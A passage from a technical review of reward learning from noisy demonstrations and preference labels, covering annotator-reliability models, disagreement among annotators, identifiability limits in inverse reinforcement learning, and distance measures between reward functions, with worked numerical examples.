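| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.00001 |

Hölder-DPO therefore acts much like a reliability weight and carries the same risk. If the model is confidently wrong early in training, the method ignores the labels that could correct it.

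Fujisawa and colleagues also estimate the share of flipped labels without a clean data set, by assuming that the correct model would give flipped labels a probability near zero. This is plausible when one answer is good and the other is gibberish, but not when the two answers are similar. They report finding substantial noise in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, and that removing the suspect labels improved several training methods.

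Estimates of how many HH-RLHF labels are wrong vary widely. R³M gave offsets to 1.2% of the labels, while Fujisawa and colleagues cite earlier reports that over 25% of feedback is inconsistent. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a general tool for finding label errors, which flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of another human data set. If almost half of a set of two-way labels were wrong, the labels would contain almost no information. These figures may be high partly because the approach scores each answer alone, so a good answer that lost to an even better one can look mislabelled.

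Pan, Yang and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, which compares labels across similar texts. It matches recorded ratings with the model's predictions, with a penalty that grows with the differences in meaning and rating. It only has to match a share of the data, so it leaves out ratings that fit neither the model nor the ratings of similar answers. The user has to choose that share, which means guessing the contamination rate. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) instead trains two reward models that select data for each other, much as the two classifiers in RIL-Co do.

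### Estimating each annotator's reliability

None of these methods uses the annotator's identity. When it is available, an algorithm can check whether a person tends to agree with the rewards that everyone's labels imply together. Crowd-BT, from 2013, gives each annotator k a reliability η_k between 0 and 1:

P(A preferred to B by k) = η_k · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η_k) · σ(r(B) − r(A))

An annotator with η = ½ labels at random, and one with η = 0 reverses every judgement. The EM weights of Cao and colleagues are based on this formula, with a language model supplying the preference probabilities. According to *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), Crowd-BT itself needed questions with known answers to set its starting values, so it partly depends on external quality labels.

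Their own method, BoRaEM, does not need such questions. It uses the softmax model with one reliability weight per annotator, P = σ(β_k · (r(A) − r(B))), and lets β_k range from −1 to 1. This formula differs from Crowd-BT's mainly when one option is obviously better. Suppose an annotator errs 14% of the time when the difference in reward is 3. At a difference of 6, Crowd-BT still predicts errors about 10% of the time, as if the annotator sometimes clicked without looking. BoRaEM predicts only 3%, because it treats the annotator as someone who looks at every pair but has trouble with close ones.

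BoRaEM fits the model by EM. Let d be the reward of the item an annotator chose minus the reward of the one they rejected, for each of their comparisons. The update is

β_k = Σd / (2 · Σκd²)

where κ is ¼ at the start and falls as the model becomes more certain of a label. Take ten comparisons between items whose rewards differ by 2. An annotator who picks the better item eight times has Σd = 12, which gives a first estimate of 0.6. Repeated updates with the rewards held fixed bring it to 0.69, the value at which the model predicts 80% correct choices. Someone who picks the worse item eight times ends up at −0.69, so their labels count in reverse. BoRaEM also fixes the scale of the rewards after each round, since the labels don't determine it.

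Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two sets of human comparisons with known answers. In one, 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older, and in the other, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read.

| Method | Faces, pairs ordered correctly | Passages, pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| BoRaEM | 79.2% | 69.6% |

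The gain on faces is tiny, probably because the people who collected that data set had already removed careless annotators with test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers until they made up 44% of all annotators, BoRaEM remained largely accurate, while ordinary Bradley–Terry lost much of its accuracy. Some spammers clicked at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some deliberately answered wrongly. However, estimating annotators' reliability slightly reduced accuracy in simulations where each annotator made few comparisons and none was adversarial.

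### When annotators simply disagree

Unlike a question about someone's age, the question of which chatbot reply is better often has no correct answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), which estimates annotator reliability for language-model training, explicitly assumes that a "latent true preference exists". *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) says there is typically no true label in this setting, because annotators may legitimately differ.

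Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined how often this happens in two data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. After setting aside pairs on which people had at most slight preferences, they found real disagreement over the better answer in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then looked for the causes of disagreement in a sample of pairs, allowing each pair to have several causes.

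| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Even the last row doesn't mean an annotator was careless, since people may notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters.

Estimating reliability from agreement can hide such a disagreement. Suppose seven of ten annotators always prefer the detailed answer and three always prefer the short one. Bradley–Terry fits a reward gap of ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 and predicts that people prefer the detailed answer 70% of the time. Crowd-BT can fit every label perfectly by giving the seven an η of 1, the three an η of 0, and the detailed answer a far higher reward. It then treats each vote for the short answer as further evidence for the detailed one, so the learned reward exaggerates the majority's preference.

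The margin also doesn't show which pairs people dispute, which is a problem for methods that look only at the margin. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small margin could identify pairs with strong disagreement. For Bradley–Terry models, the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, whether the training data were majority votes or every individual label. The margins were about as large on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. A filter like RIME's would therefore tend to discard the minority's labels along with the real mistakes.

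Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each answer's reward, so it can represent an answer that some people love and others hate. The model chose the preferred answer as accurately as Bradley–Terry (66% on MultiPref for both) and raised the AUC for finding disputed pairs to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which is still far from reliable. It needs training data with several labels per pair, but can then flag likely disputes among pairs that only one person has judged.

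## When noise cannot be told from intent

A vote for the shorter answer looks the same whether it reflects a mistake or a different taste. Demonstrations have the same ambiguity. Without quality labels, a method has to resolve it by assuming something about how good and bad behaviour differ.

RIL-Co assumes that a majority of the demonstrations are good. Methods that give more weight to common actions assume that errors are independent, so demonstrators agree more often on good actions than on mistakes. The softmax choice model assumes that mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare. A prior can add the assumption that most people are careful, or that nobody does worse than random. These assumptions matter most when a quantity is not identifiable, meaning that several of its possible values explain the data equally well.

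### One set of counts, many possible gaps

Take the 100 choices from the example with ten people, 86 of A and 14 of B, but suppose nobody recorded who made which. Assume that a share π of the choices were random and the rest followed the softmax model with α = 1 and a gap of d. The probability of a B is then

π/2 + (1 − π)·σ(−d)

Every combination of π and d that gives this 0.14 fits the counts equally well. If no choices were random, the gap is 1.8. If 20 were random, they account for about 10 of the Bs, leaving only 4 among the other 80 choices and a gap of ln(76/4) ≈ 2.9. If 28 were random, they account for all 14 Bs and the gap is infinite. So the gap can be anything from 1.8 upwards, and another million choices would only make the 0.14 more precise.

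Knowing who made each choice helps, provided that each person is either always careful or always random. The table compares how probable the ten individual records are under combinations that fit the totals equally well.

| Share that is random | Gap | Probability of the ten records, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 170,000 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 790,000 |
| 25% | 3.9 | 220,000 |
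| 28% | infinite | 0.1 |

The best overall fit has about 10% random people and a gap of 3.07, the value that EM found earlier. It is not in the table because it predicts that only 9% of all choices are B. Even someone who chooses at random rarely picks B ten times in a row.

With enough people, two choices each would be sufficient. Let m₁ be the share of As among all choices, m₂ the share of people who choose A both times, and p the probability that a careful person chooses A. Then

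m₁ − ½ = (1 − π)·(p − ½)

m₂ − ¼ = (1 − π)·(p² − ¼)

Dividing the second line by the first gives p + ½, which does not depend on π, so p can be calculated from two observable shares. This works only because reliability persists from one choice to the next. If everyone's attention lapsed at random moments instead, the individual records would contain no more information about π and d than the totals. The version of robust Bayesian IRL with one α per action has this problem.

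### When unreliable people agree

However many people choose at random, A stays above 50% as long as some people are careful, and enough data will show it. People who all make the same mistake are more dangerous because they can reverse the result.

Suppose the nine good people are joined by a group who always choose B, and the model again allows each person to be careful or random. The choices could mean either that A is better and the newcomers are random, or that B is better and the nine are random. The nine people's choices are about 10²⁰ times more probable with a gap of 3.07 than if they chose at random. Each newcomer's ten Bs are up to 1,024 times more probable with a strong preference for B than under random choice. Six newcomers therefore contribute a factor of about 10¹⁸, which is smaller than the nine people's factor, and seven contribute about 10²¹, which is larger.

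With seven newcomers, a minority of the sixteen people, the better fit is that B is the right choice and the nine good people were guessing. This is because the newcomers are perfectly consistent, while the nine slipped four times. Likelihood depends on a group's consistency as well as its size, so an honest majority does not guarantee the right conclusion. Fixing the share of random people at 10% in advance only raises the number of newcomers needed from seven to eight. Information from outside the choices would resolve the ambiguity, which is why LEOS-IL has an expert check a few state-action pairs.

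### Reward scale and reliability

Even when all demonstrators are equally careful, their behaviour determines only the product of α and the Q-values, as the log-odds relation showed. This ambiguity is sometimes harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a learner who uses the wrong α still recovers a reward function that ranks all policies correctly, and that this is the only error the softmax model tolerates by that standard. If the learned reward function only has to have the right optimal policies, the model tolerates many other errors, as long as the demonstrator takes every action with some probability and the best action is the most likely.

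The two standards differ in a case where α varies from place to place. Suppose drivers have α = 0.5 downtown and α = 1 in the suburbs, and a wrong turn reduces reward by 4 downtown and by 3 in the suburbs. A method that assumes α = 1 everywhere infers reductions of 2 and 3. It still finds the best turn at each junction. But if roadworks force a driver to make one of the two wrong turns, the learned reward function ranks the downtown turn higher, although it is the worse one.

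Estimating a separate β_i for each demonstrator solves this only if their experience overlaps. When two people face the same choice, the ratio of their log-odds is β₁/β₂, so the data determine their relative reliability. If one drives only downtown and the other only in the suburbs, an analyst can double the first person's β and halve all the downtown gaps without changing the fit. Features that both districts share, such as speed limits, can restore the link. (IRLEED has a further ambiguity, a constant that can move between the shared reward and everyone's biases.)

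### Behaviour alone does not separate goals from irrationality

The softmax model limits what can count as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without such a limit. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases. The observer knows the resulting policy, π = p(R), exactly, but not R or p.

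Every reward function is then compatible with every policy, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Applied to the tenth person, who chose B ten times, three of the explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss look like this:

| Planner | Reward function | What the ten Bs mean |
|---|---|---|
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person likes B and never errs |
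| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person dislikes B and always errs |
| produces the same policy for any reward function | 0 everywhere | The person has no goal |

Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since they can plan badly in any of them. Acting on the wrong explanation can also lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, for any policy an assistant might follow, there is a reward function under which that policy's loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

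Preferring the simplest explanation does not help choose among the three in the table, because all three are about as simple as an explanation of π can be. Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces π, so no explanation can be much simpler than π itself. A few lines of code turn π into any of the three explanations, so none of them is much more complex than π either.

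Reversing the signs in the true explanation also takes very little code. The reversed explanation describes a person who has the opposite goals and acts against them. It is about as simple as the true one, so we can't distinguish what someone wants from its opposite by preferring the simpler explanation.

The remaining step is to show that a sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove. A full account of someone's biases would have to say, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and people's own judgements change with the order of the questions. A sensible explanation has to settle all these points, which π leaves open. The argument also depends on the programming language,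 because in a contrived language the sensible explanation could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the argument to languages that can express basic operations briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, because they constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes and often agree. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough to tell preferences from mistakes. They mention one promising attempt, which starts with a planner close to the softmax model and adapts it to a systematically irrational agent. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes their impossibility result more narrowly, as applying to a learner with a single data set and a preference for joint simplicity. A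 learner with a different preference might succeed.

Methods that estimate reliability already make normative assumptions. Restricting α to values between 0 and 1 rules out a person who always errs, and a prior that favours values near 1 makes it improbable that the person has no goal. A reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does remains possible unless the features or the prior on rewards exclude it. These assumptions may well be right for taxi drivers, but observing their routes can't confirm them.

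### What more environments can reveal

If the choice model is fixed and correct, more environments help identify the reward function. Behaviour in one environment leaves one arbitrary number per state undetermined, the h from the first section. A second expert with the same reward function but different transition probabilities or a different discount factor leaves a second set of undetermined numbers, but both sets must produce the same reward function.

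*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for whether data from two experts determine the reward function up to a constant. The test uses a matrix built from the experts' transition probabilities and discount factors. With S states, the data determine the reward to this extent if and only if the matrix has rank 2S − 1. An analyst who knows the two environments can check this before collecting any demonstrations.

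Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward function in environments with a variable that changes by itself, such as the weather, because a bonus for every rainy day would not change anyone's choices. Their positive result also requires every expert to optimise the same reward function with the same known amount of randomness, so it can't show which of two experts is unreliable.

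### When the choice model is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate examine how far small errors in the assumptions can distort the learned reward. They measure the distortion with a distance between reward functions that is 0 when both rank all policies the same way and can't exceed 1. For any choice model that changes smoothly with the reward, they prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce an error close to 1 in the learned reward.

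The softmax model shows how this can happen. With a gap of 0.01, a person chooses A 50.25% of the time, and with a gap of −0.01, 49.75% of the time, so opposite preferences produce almost the same behaviour. This is a worst case. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all reward functions, but typical errors may be much smaller. In the example with ten people, changing one of the 86 As to a B only moves the gap from 1.82 to 1.73.

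A wrong discount factor causes a different kind of error. If the observer assumes a discount factor of γ₁, adding γ₁·h(s′) − h(s) to the reward does not change the predicted behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator's actual discount factor is γ₂. The added term can be split into two parts:

γ₁·h(s′) − h(s) = [γ₂·h(s′) − h(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)·h(s′)

The part in brackets does not affect the demonstrator's behaviour, but the rest does. With γ₁ = 0.95, γ₂ = 0.96 and h = 1,000 in some state, the rest is a penalty of 10 for entering that state, which would overwhelm ordinary rewards of around 1. Skalse and Abate prove that for any two different discount factors, however close, some reward functions lead to an error of at least 0.5. They prove the same for transition probabilities. A prior that favours moderate rewards would make an h of 1,000 unlikely, and they acknowledge that restricting the possible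 reward functions may avoid some of these results.

Reliability weights can't repair such errors, because the observer misreads every demonstrator in the same way. They could even make the errors worse. If drivers who plan far ahead take turns that look suboptimal under the assumed discount factor, the method will lower their α. A wrong list of options has a similar effect, and Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that it can be catastrophic. A driver who avoids a closed street will seem careless to an observer who thinks it is open.

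### Demonstrators with another goal

The driver of a vacant taxi is looking for passengers, not driving badly. Discarding such trips makes sense if the goal is only to learn the road costs for occupied taxis, as in the Shenzhen test, but it also discards good evidence about how drivers search.

Mixture methods keep this evidence by learning several reward functions. Babes and colleagues proposed one based on EM in 2011. As *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions* (2023) describes it, the E-step sorts the demonstrations into clusters and the M-step applies IRL to each cluster. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, give a version for maximum-entropy IRL. Let ψ_j be the share of demonstrations that pursue goal j, and θ_j the reward weights for that goal. The probability that trajectory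 τ_i pursues goal j is

w_ij = ψ_j·P(τ_i | θ_j) / Σ_k ψ_k·P(τ_i | θ_k)

The M-step refits each θ_j, counting trajectory i with weight w_ij, and sets ψ_j to the average of these weights. The EM used earlier on the ten people is a special case with two goals, where the reward for one is fixed at zero everywhere instead of being learned. Someone with that reward function chooses at random, so that goal is equivalent to noise.

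The method of Babes and colleagues requires the number of goals to be set in advance. Later methods infer it, usually by giving each demonstration some probability of starting a new cluster. Islam describes one that Choi and Kim built on Bayesian IRL in 2012. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a neural network in which all goals share reward features but each has its own way of combining them. Rajasekaran and colleagues reduce computation by solving the IRL problem only partially in each round and dropping unlikely clusters. They prove that their algorithm still converges, though possibly to a local optimum.

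A mixture method should decide whether unusual behaviour is noise or a second goal based first on how consistent the behaviour is. Suppose an unusual person makes ten choices between A and B. Under the noise explanation, each choice is a coin toss. Under the second-goal explanation, the person chooses B with some fixed probability, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. The table shows how many times more probable the choices are under the second explanation than under the first.

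| Bs in ten choices | Second goal relative to noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 93 |
| 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.4 |

Ten Bs are strong evidence of a second goal, but seven or eight are inconclusive. When the behaviour is close to random, the more flexible explanation is less well supported, because it also assigns probability to patterns that did not occur.

Consistency still doesn't show whether the person prefers B, is mistaken about it or is sabotaging the task. Sequential tasks offer better evidence, because a real goal should explain behaviour in different situations. If a driver waits outside hotels in the evening and near the station when trains arrive, a reward for finding passengers explains both habits and predicts what the driver will do near a concert hall. An analyst can test such a prediction on trips the algorithm has not seen. The test is informative only if the reward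 function is limited to a few features, because a function with a free value for every state and action can explain any fixed habit, however foolish, as a second goal.

Rajasekaran and colleagues suggest that the clusters may sometimes have a simpler cause, a feature missing from the reward function. In the taxi data, adding a feature for whether a passenger is on board might let one reward function explain both occupied and vacant trips.

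A mixture method also doesn't identify which goal the user cares about. Choosing the largest cluster brings back the majority assumption. Choosing by inspection requires someone to label the clusters, though this takes much less work than labelling every trip.

### Keeping every reward function that fits

Kim and colleagues avoid choice models and clusters. They rely instead on the external quality label described in the first section, a declared limit ε_k on each demonstrator's shortfall. They describe behaviour by its occupancy d(s,a), the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The return under a reward function r is then the sum of r(s,a)·d(s,a), written r·d, and demonstrator k falls short of the best return by

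SubOpt(r, d_k) = max r·d − r·d_k

where the maximum is over all possible policies. The method keeps every reward function for which SubOpt(r, d_k) ≤ ε_k for all demonstrators. In the theory, rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale. All the conditions are linear, so standard linear programming can handle them.

In the example with A and B, let D be the reward of A minus the reward of B. If someone who always chose A has a limit of 0.1, D must be at least −0.1. The tenth person, who always chose B, falls short by D if A is better. If that person's limit is 1, D can be as high as 1, but a limit of 0.1 keeps D to at most 0.1, which rules out any clear advantage for A. The declared limit therefore serves the same purpose as an estimated reliability weight in other methods.

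Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends a share u of the time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator has visited and has a limit below u/Z, where Z is the number of pairs visited so far. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is demanding. Since u can't exceed 1, a limit of 0.1 meets it only if Z is below ten.

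Two further theorems bound the error, measured as the largest amount by which truly optimal behaviour falls short under any remaining reward function. Both assume that the true reward functions satisfy all the declared limits. The first says that the error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and has small limits. More precisely, the error is at most the smallest value of

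(total difference between the mixture's occupancy and the optimal one) + (the mixture's average limit)

The second theorem does not require anyone to be nearly optimal. Let d* be the optimal occupancy, r′ a correct reward function and r̃ a wrong one under which d* falls short by more than δ. For any demonstrator k,

SubOpt(r̃, d_k) = SubOpt(r̃, d*) + (r̃ − r′)·(d* − d_k) + SubOpt(r′, d_k)

The first term on the right is greater than δ. If the middle term is not negative and the last is at least ε_k − δ, the total exceeds ε_k, so demonstrator k's limit rules out r̃. If every such wrong reward function is ruled out in this way by some demonstrator, the error is at most δ. The condition on the last term requires the limits to be tight as well as true, since a very loose limit is safe but rules out little.

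Because the method intersects constraints, bad demonstrators can't override a good one, however many there are, as long as their limits are accurate. Kim and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy IRL lacks this protection. They combine one nearly optimal demonstrator with many who always make the wrong choice, and the maximum-entropy estimate favours the wrong action. The proof fixes each demonstrator's β in advance, but learning non-negative values of β would not help in this example because the bad demonstrators agree with one another perfectly.

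The test used a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew a single, different portal and otherwise took the best route without portals. The table shows how far optimal behaviour fell short under the learned reward function, averaged over 20 random maps; lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
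|---|---|---|---|
| increasingly knowledgeable | Kim and colleagues | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| increasingly knowledgeable | maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| each knows a different portal | Kim and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| each knows a different portal | maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The results with complementary demonstrators are more striking because none of those demonstrators was close to optimal. When all 20 were present, 19 ignored any given portal, so a method that follows common behaviour learns to ignore it too.

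The comparison is less informative about methods that estimate reliability. Kim and colleagues fixed β at 1 for every demonstrator in the maximum-entropy baseline. They also required the baseline's rewards to sum to 1, so it could not make up for a low β with larger rewards, as maximum-entropy IRL normally can. Learning a β for each demonstrator might have helped when some knew more portals than others, but probably less when everyone knew one portal, because they were then about equally good. ILEED, which can estimate expertise separately for each state, would have been a more suitable competitor, but they didn't test it.

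The paper's own method used a declared limit of 0.1 for everyone, so it did not require knowing who was better. Users without reliable limits could follow the paper's suggestion to start with loose ones and tighten them while monitoring performance on validation data, but this again requires some way to tell good performance from bad.

A second test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require a series of calls to five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues measured the win rate, which is how often the learned scores ranked a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. It averaged 0.702 for their method and 0.323 for maximum entropy, again with β fixed at 1. Their method's win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five.

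Part of this advantage may come from extra information. Many reward functions usually satisfy all the limits, and the method chooses the one under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a baseline known or assumed to be much worse. In the arithmetic test, the baseline was a solution with every tool replaced by "unknown". This baseline gave the method information that the demonstrators' most common mistake was bad, while the maximum-entropy method had to infer this from the demonstrations alone.

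## Checking a claimed gain in robustness

Every method described so far relies on assumptions that the demonstrations can't confirm, so a claim of robustness needs a test on data with known answers. The test also has to measure the intended result, whether that is finding the bad demonstrations, recovering the reward function or producing a good policy, because success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

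In the example with ten people, the plain softmax model makes the tenth person easy to spot and picks the right option, but it still underestimates the gap. In the student experiment by Perdikis, a shared bias had the opposite effect. The error in the reward was small, but the policy sometimes missed the goal.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, found a sharper contrast in a simulated maze. They tested several methods, including adversarial IRL (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that tries to extract a reusable reward function from the classifier. They scored the policy that AIRL trained alongside the reward function, then trained a new policy from scratch on the finished reward function. The table shows returns under the true reward; higher is better.

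| Source of the reward function | Policy trained along with it | New policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 |
| Comparisons of trajectories | – | −5.6 |
| AIRL, reward depends on the state | −5.4 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −5.1 | −30.7 |

Gleave and colleagues suggest that AIRL's reward functions are reasonable for the moves its own policies make but misleading elsewhere. Judged by those policies alone, AIRL would appear to have learned the task.

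Retraining is a better test of the reward function, but it can also mislead. Suppose drivers prefer the bridge to the tunnel and the tunnel to the ferry, and the learned reward function reverses the last two. A policy trained on it still takes the bridge, so the error doesn't affect its behavior until the bridge closes. A correct reward function can also look bad if the training algorithm fails to find a good policy for it.

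### Distances between reward functions

When the true reward function is available, researchers can compare the learned function with it directly. Zheng and colleagues used the mean squared difference, which penalises changes that don't affect behaviour. Suppose a driver makes a single choice among a bridge, a tunnel and a ferry, whose true rewards are 3, 2 and 0. Adding 10 to each reward wouldn't change which option is best, but the mean squared difference would be 100.

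| Learned rewards | Change | Mean squared error | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1, 0 | all halved | 1.1 | 0 |
| 13, 12, 10 | 10 added to each | 100 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 0 | best two swapped | 0.7 | 0.33 |

Squared error favours the last estimate, the only one that leads to the wrong choice.

The last column uses the equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC), which Gleave and colleagues proposed. In sequential tasks it also has to ignore the arbitrary number h per state that leaves behaviour unchanged. It does this by adjusting the reward of each move from s to s′ with action a:

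C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

The average E runs over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If someone adds γh(s′) − h(s) to every reward, the terms containing h cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of moves:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The result is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exactly opposite ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing the adjustment exactly requires every possible move, so this is only practical in small environments. In larger ones, the adjustment must be estimated from samples.

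The measured distance between two reward functions depends on which moves are used to measure it. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true one except near a single distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's moves, but 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random moves. A policy trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on AIRL's rewards. A test of robustness should therefore include places that only the bad demonstrators visited, because a method that discards their demonstrations also discards most of its evidence about those places.

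Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much return one loses by optimising the wrong reward function, but their bound is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below 1/8, even when the transitions used to compute the distance match the policies' transitions perfectly.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One version calculates each action's advantage over a fixed policy, such as moving at random:

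c(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

V is the value of a state under that fixed policy. STARC then rescales the advantages to a standard size and measures the distance between the two sets. The distance is 0 exactly when both reward functions rank all policies the same way in that environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a small STARC distance, unlike a small EPIC distance, is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss relative to the range of returns that the environment allows.

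Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. They measured how well the distance between two reward functions correlated with the loss from optimising the wrong one. The correlation was 0.856 for one version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. STARC depends on the transition probabilities, so it suits reward functions that will be used in a known environment. EPIC does not depend on them, which is an advantage when the road network may change. STARC distances estimated from samples are better for ranking reward functions than as absolute values. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance was 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 between exactly opposite ones.

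Both measures ignore the scale of the rewards, but unreliable demonstrations shrink it. In the example with ten people, the measures put gaps of 1.8 and 3.1 at distance 0, even though A is still worth choosing after a charge of 2.5 only if the gap is 3.1. The measures do detect uneven shrinkage. If 10% of choices are random, a true gap of 1 looks like 0.89 and a true gap of 4 looks like 2.6, so the proportions change too. Anyone who needs to weigh learned rewards against known costs should also report the scale factor that best maps the learned rewards onto the true ones.

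### Labels that enter through tuning

A method can train without labels and still depend on them, because someone has to choose its prior, its thresholds and when to stop training. If researchers make these choices to maximize true return or detection of known anomalies, the result shows how well the method could work for a user who already had the labels. Zheng and colleagues may have chosen their 2014 settings this way.

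The choice of settings can have a large effect on final scores. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) reports the spread of these scores across many sampled settings, on a scale where 1 is roughly the expert's level.

| Rank of the setting | Ant | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than 90% | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Better than 95% | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Better than 99% | 0.92 | 1.10 | 0.79 |
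| Best | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.02 |

Suppose two teams run the same algorithm on Ant and each keeps its best result. The team that tries 5 random settings has a 23% chance of reaching 0.56, while the team that tries 50 has a 92% chance. If the second team calls its version a new method, it will seem to have found an improvement.

Equal tuning removes this advantage. For *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (2021), the researchers sampled 1,000 settings per environment and trained every algorithm on them, baselines included. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) offers two alternatives. One is to tune shared settings for a competing method and then use them for all methods. The other is to report the score a user should expect from the best of k random settings. With N results sorted from worst to best, v₁ to v_N, this is

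Σ vᵢ · [(i/N)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵏ]

Plotting the score against k, the number of attempts, shows whether a method is better or only had more attempts. These steps make the comparison fair, but the scores still overstate the performance that a user who can't measure return should expect.

### Choosing settings without the true reward

Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, studied what such a user can do. They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks, using behavioural cloning and two methods in which the agent practises in the environment. They then simulated a practitioner who tries 25 hyperparameter settings and picks one using a substitute for the true return.

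The best substitute was state divergence, which measures how far the states the learner visits are from those in the demonstrations. Using it to choose both the algorithm and the settings gave an average return similar to the demonstrator's. Comparing the learner's actions with the recorded ones worked less well, since it doesn't account for where an error leads. The learned reward was usually worse still, partly because the classifier in adversarial imitation keeps changing, so scores from different runs aren't comparable.

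Hussenot and colleagues found that every algorithm did much better on four robotic-hand tasks when they selected settings by true return. Some policies selected this way beat the expert they were imitating, which the team regards as an artefact of the selection.

All their demonstrations came from experts, and the best substitute probably fails when some don't. In the example with ten people, a learner that chooses A 86% of the time matches the data perfectly, while one that has learned the gap of 3.07 chooses A 96% of the time and looks worse. Any measure of closeness to contaminated demonstrations therefore favours the noise-unaware method. Weighting the demonstrations by their estimated reliability doesn't solve the problem, because a setting that gives weight only to the people easiest to imitate would then score well.

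Probabilistic methods can do better by scoring the whole model, including its account of the unreliable people, on held-out data. A model with 10% random people and a gap of 3.07 makes the ten records about a million times more probable than the plain model with a gap of 1.8. But the score measures only fit, so a wrong model can still score well if enough people consistently choose B.

Later work has mostly concerned when to stop training. *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022) compares methods with and without the true reward as a stopping criterion. Without it, the adversarial methods gave widely varying results. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) divides the agent's learned reward by the expert's, in the hope that classifier errors cancel. With contaminated data, the denominator would be unreliable.

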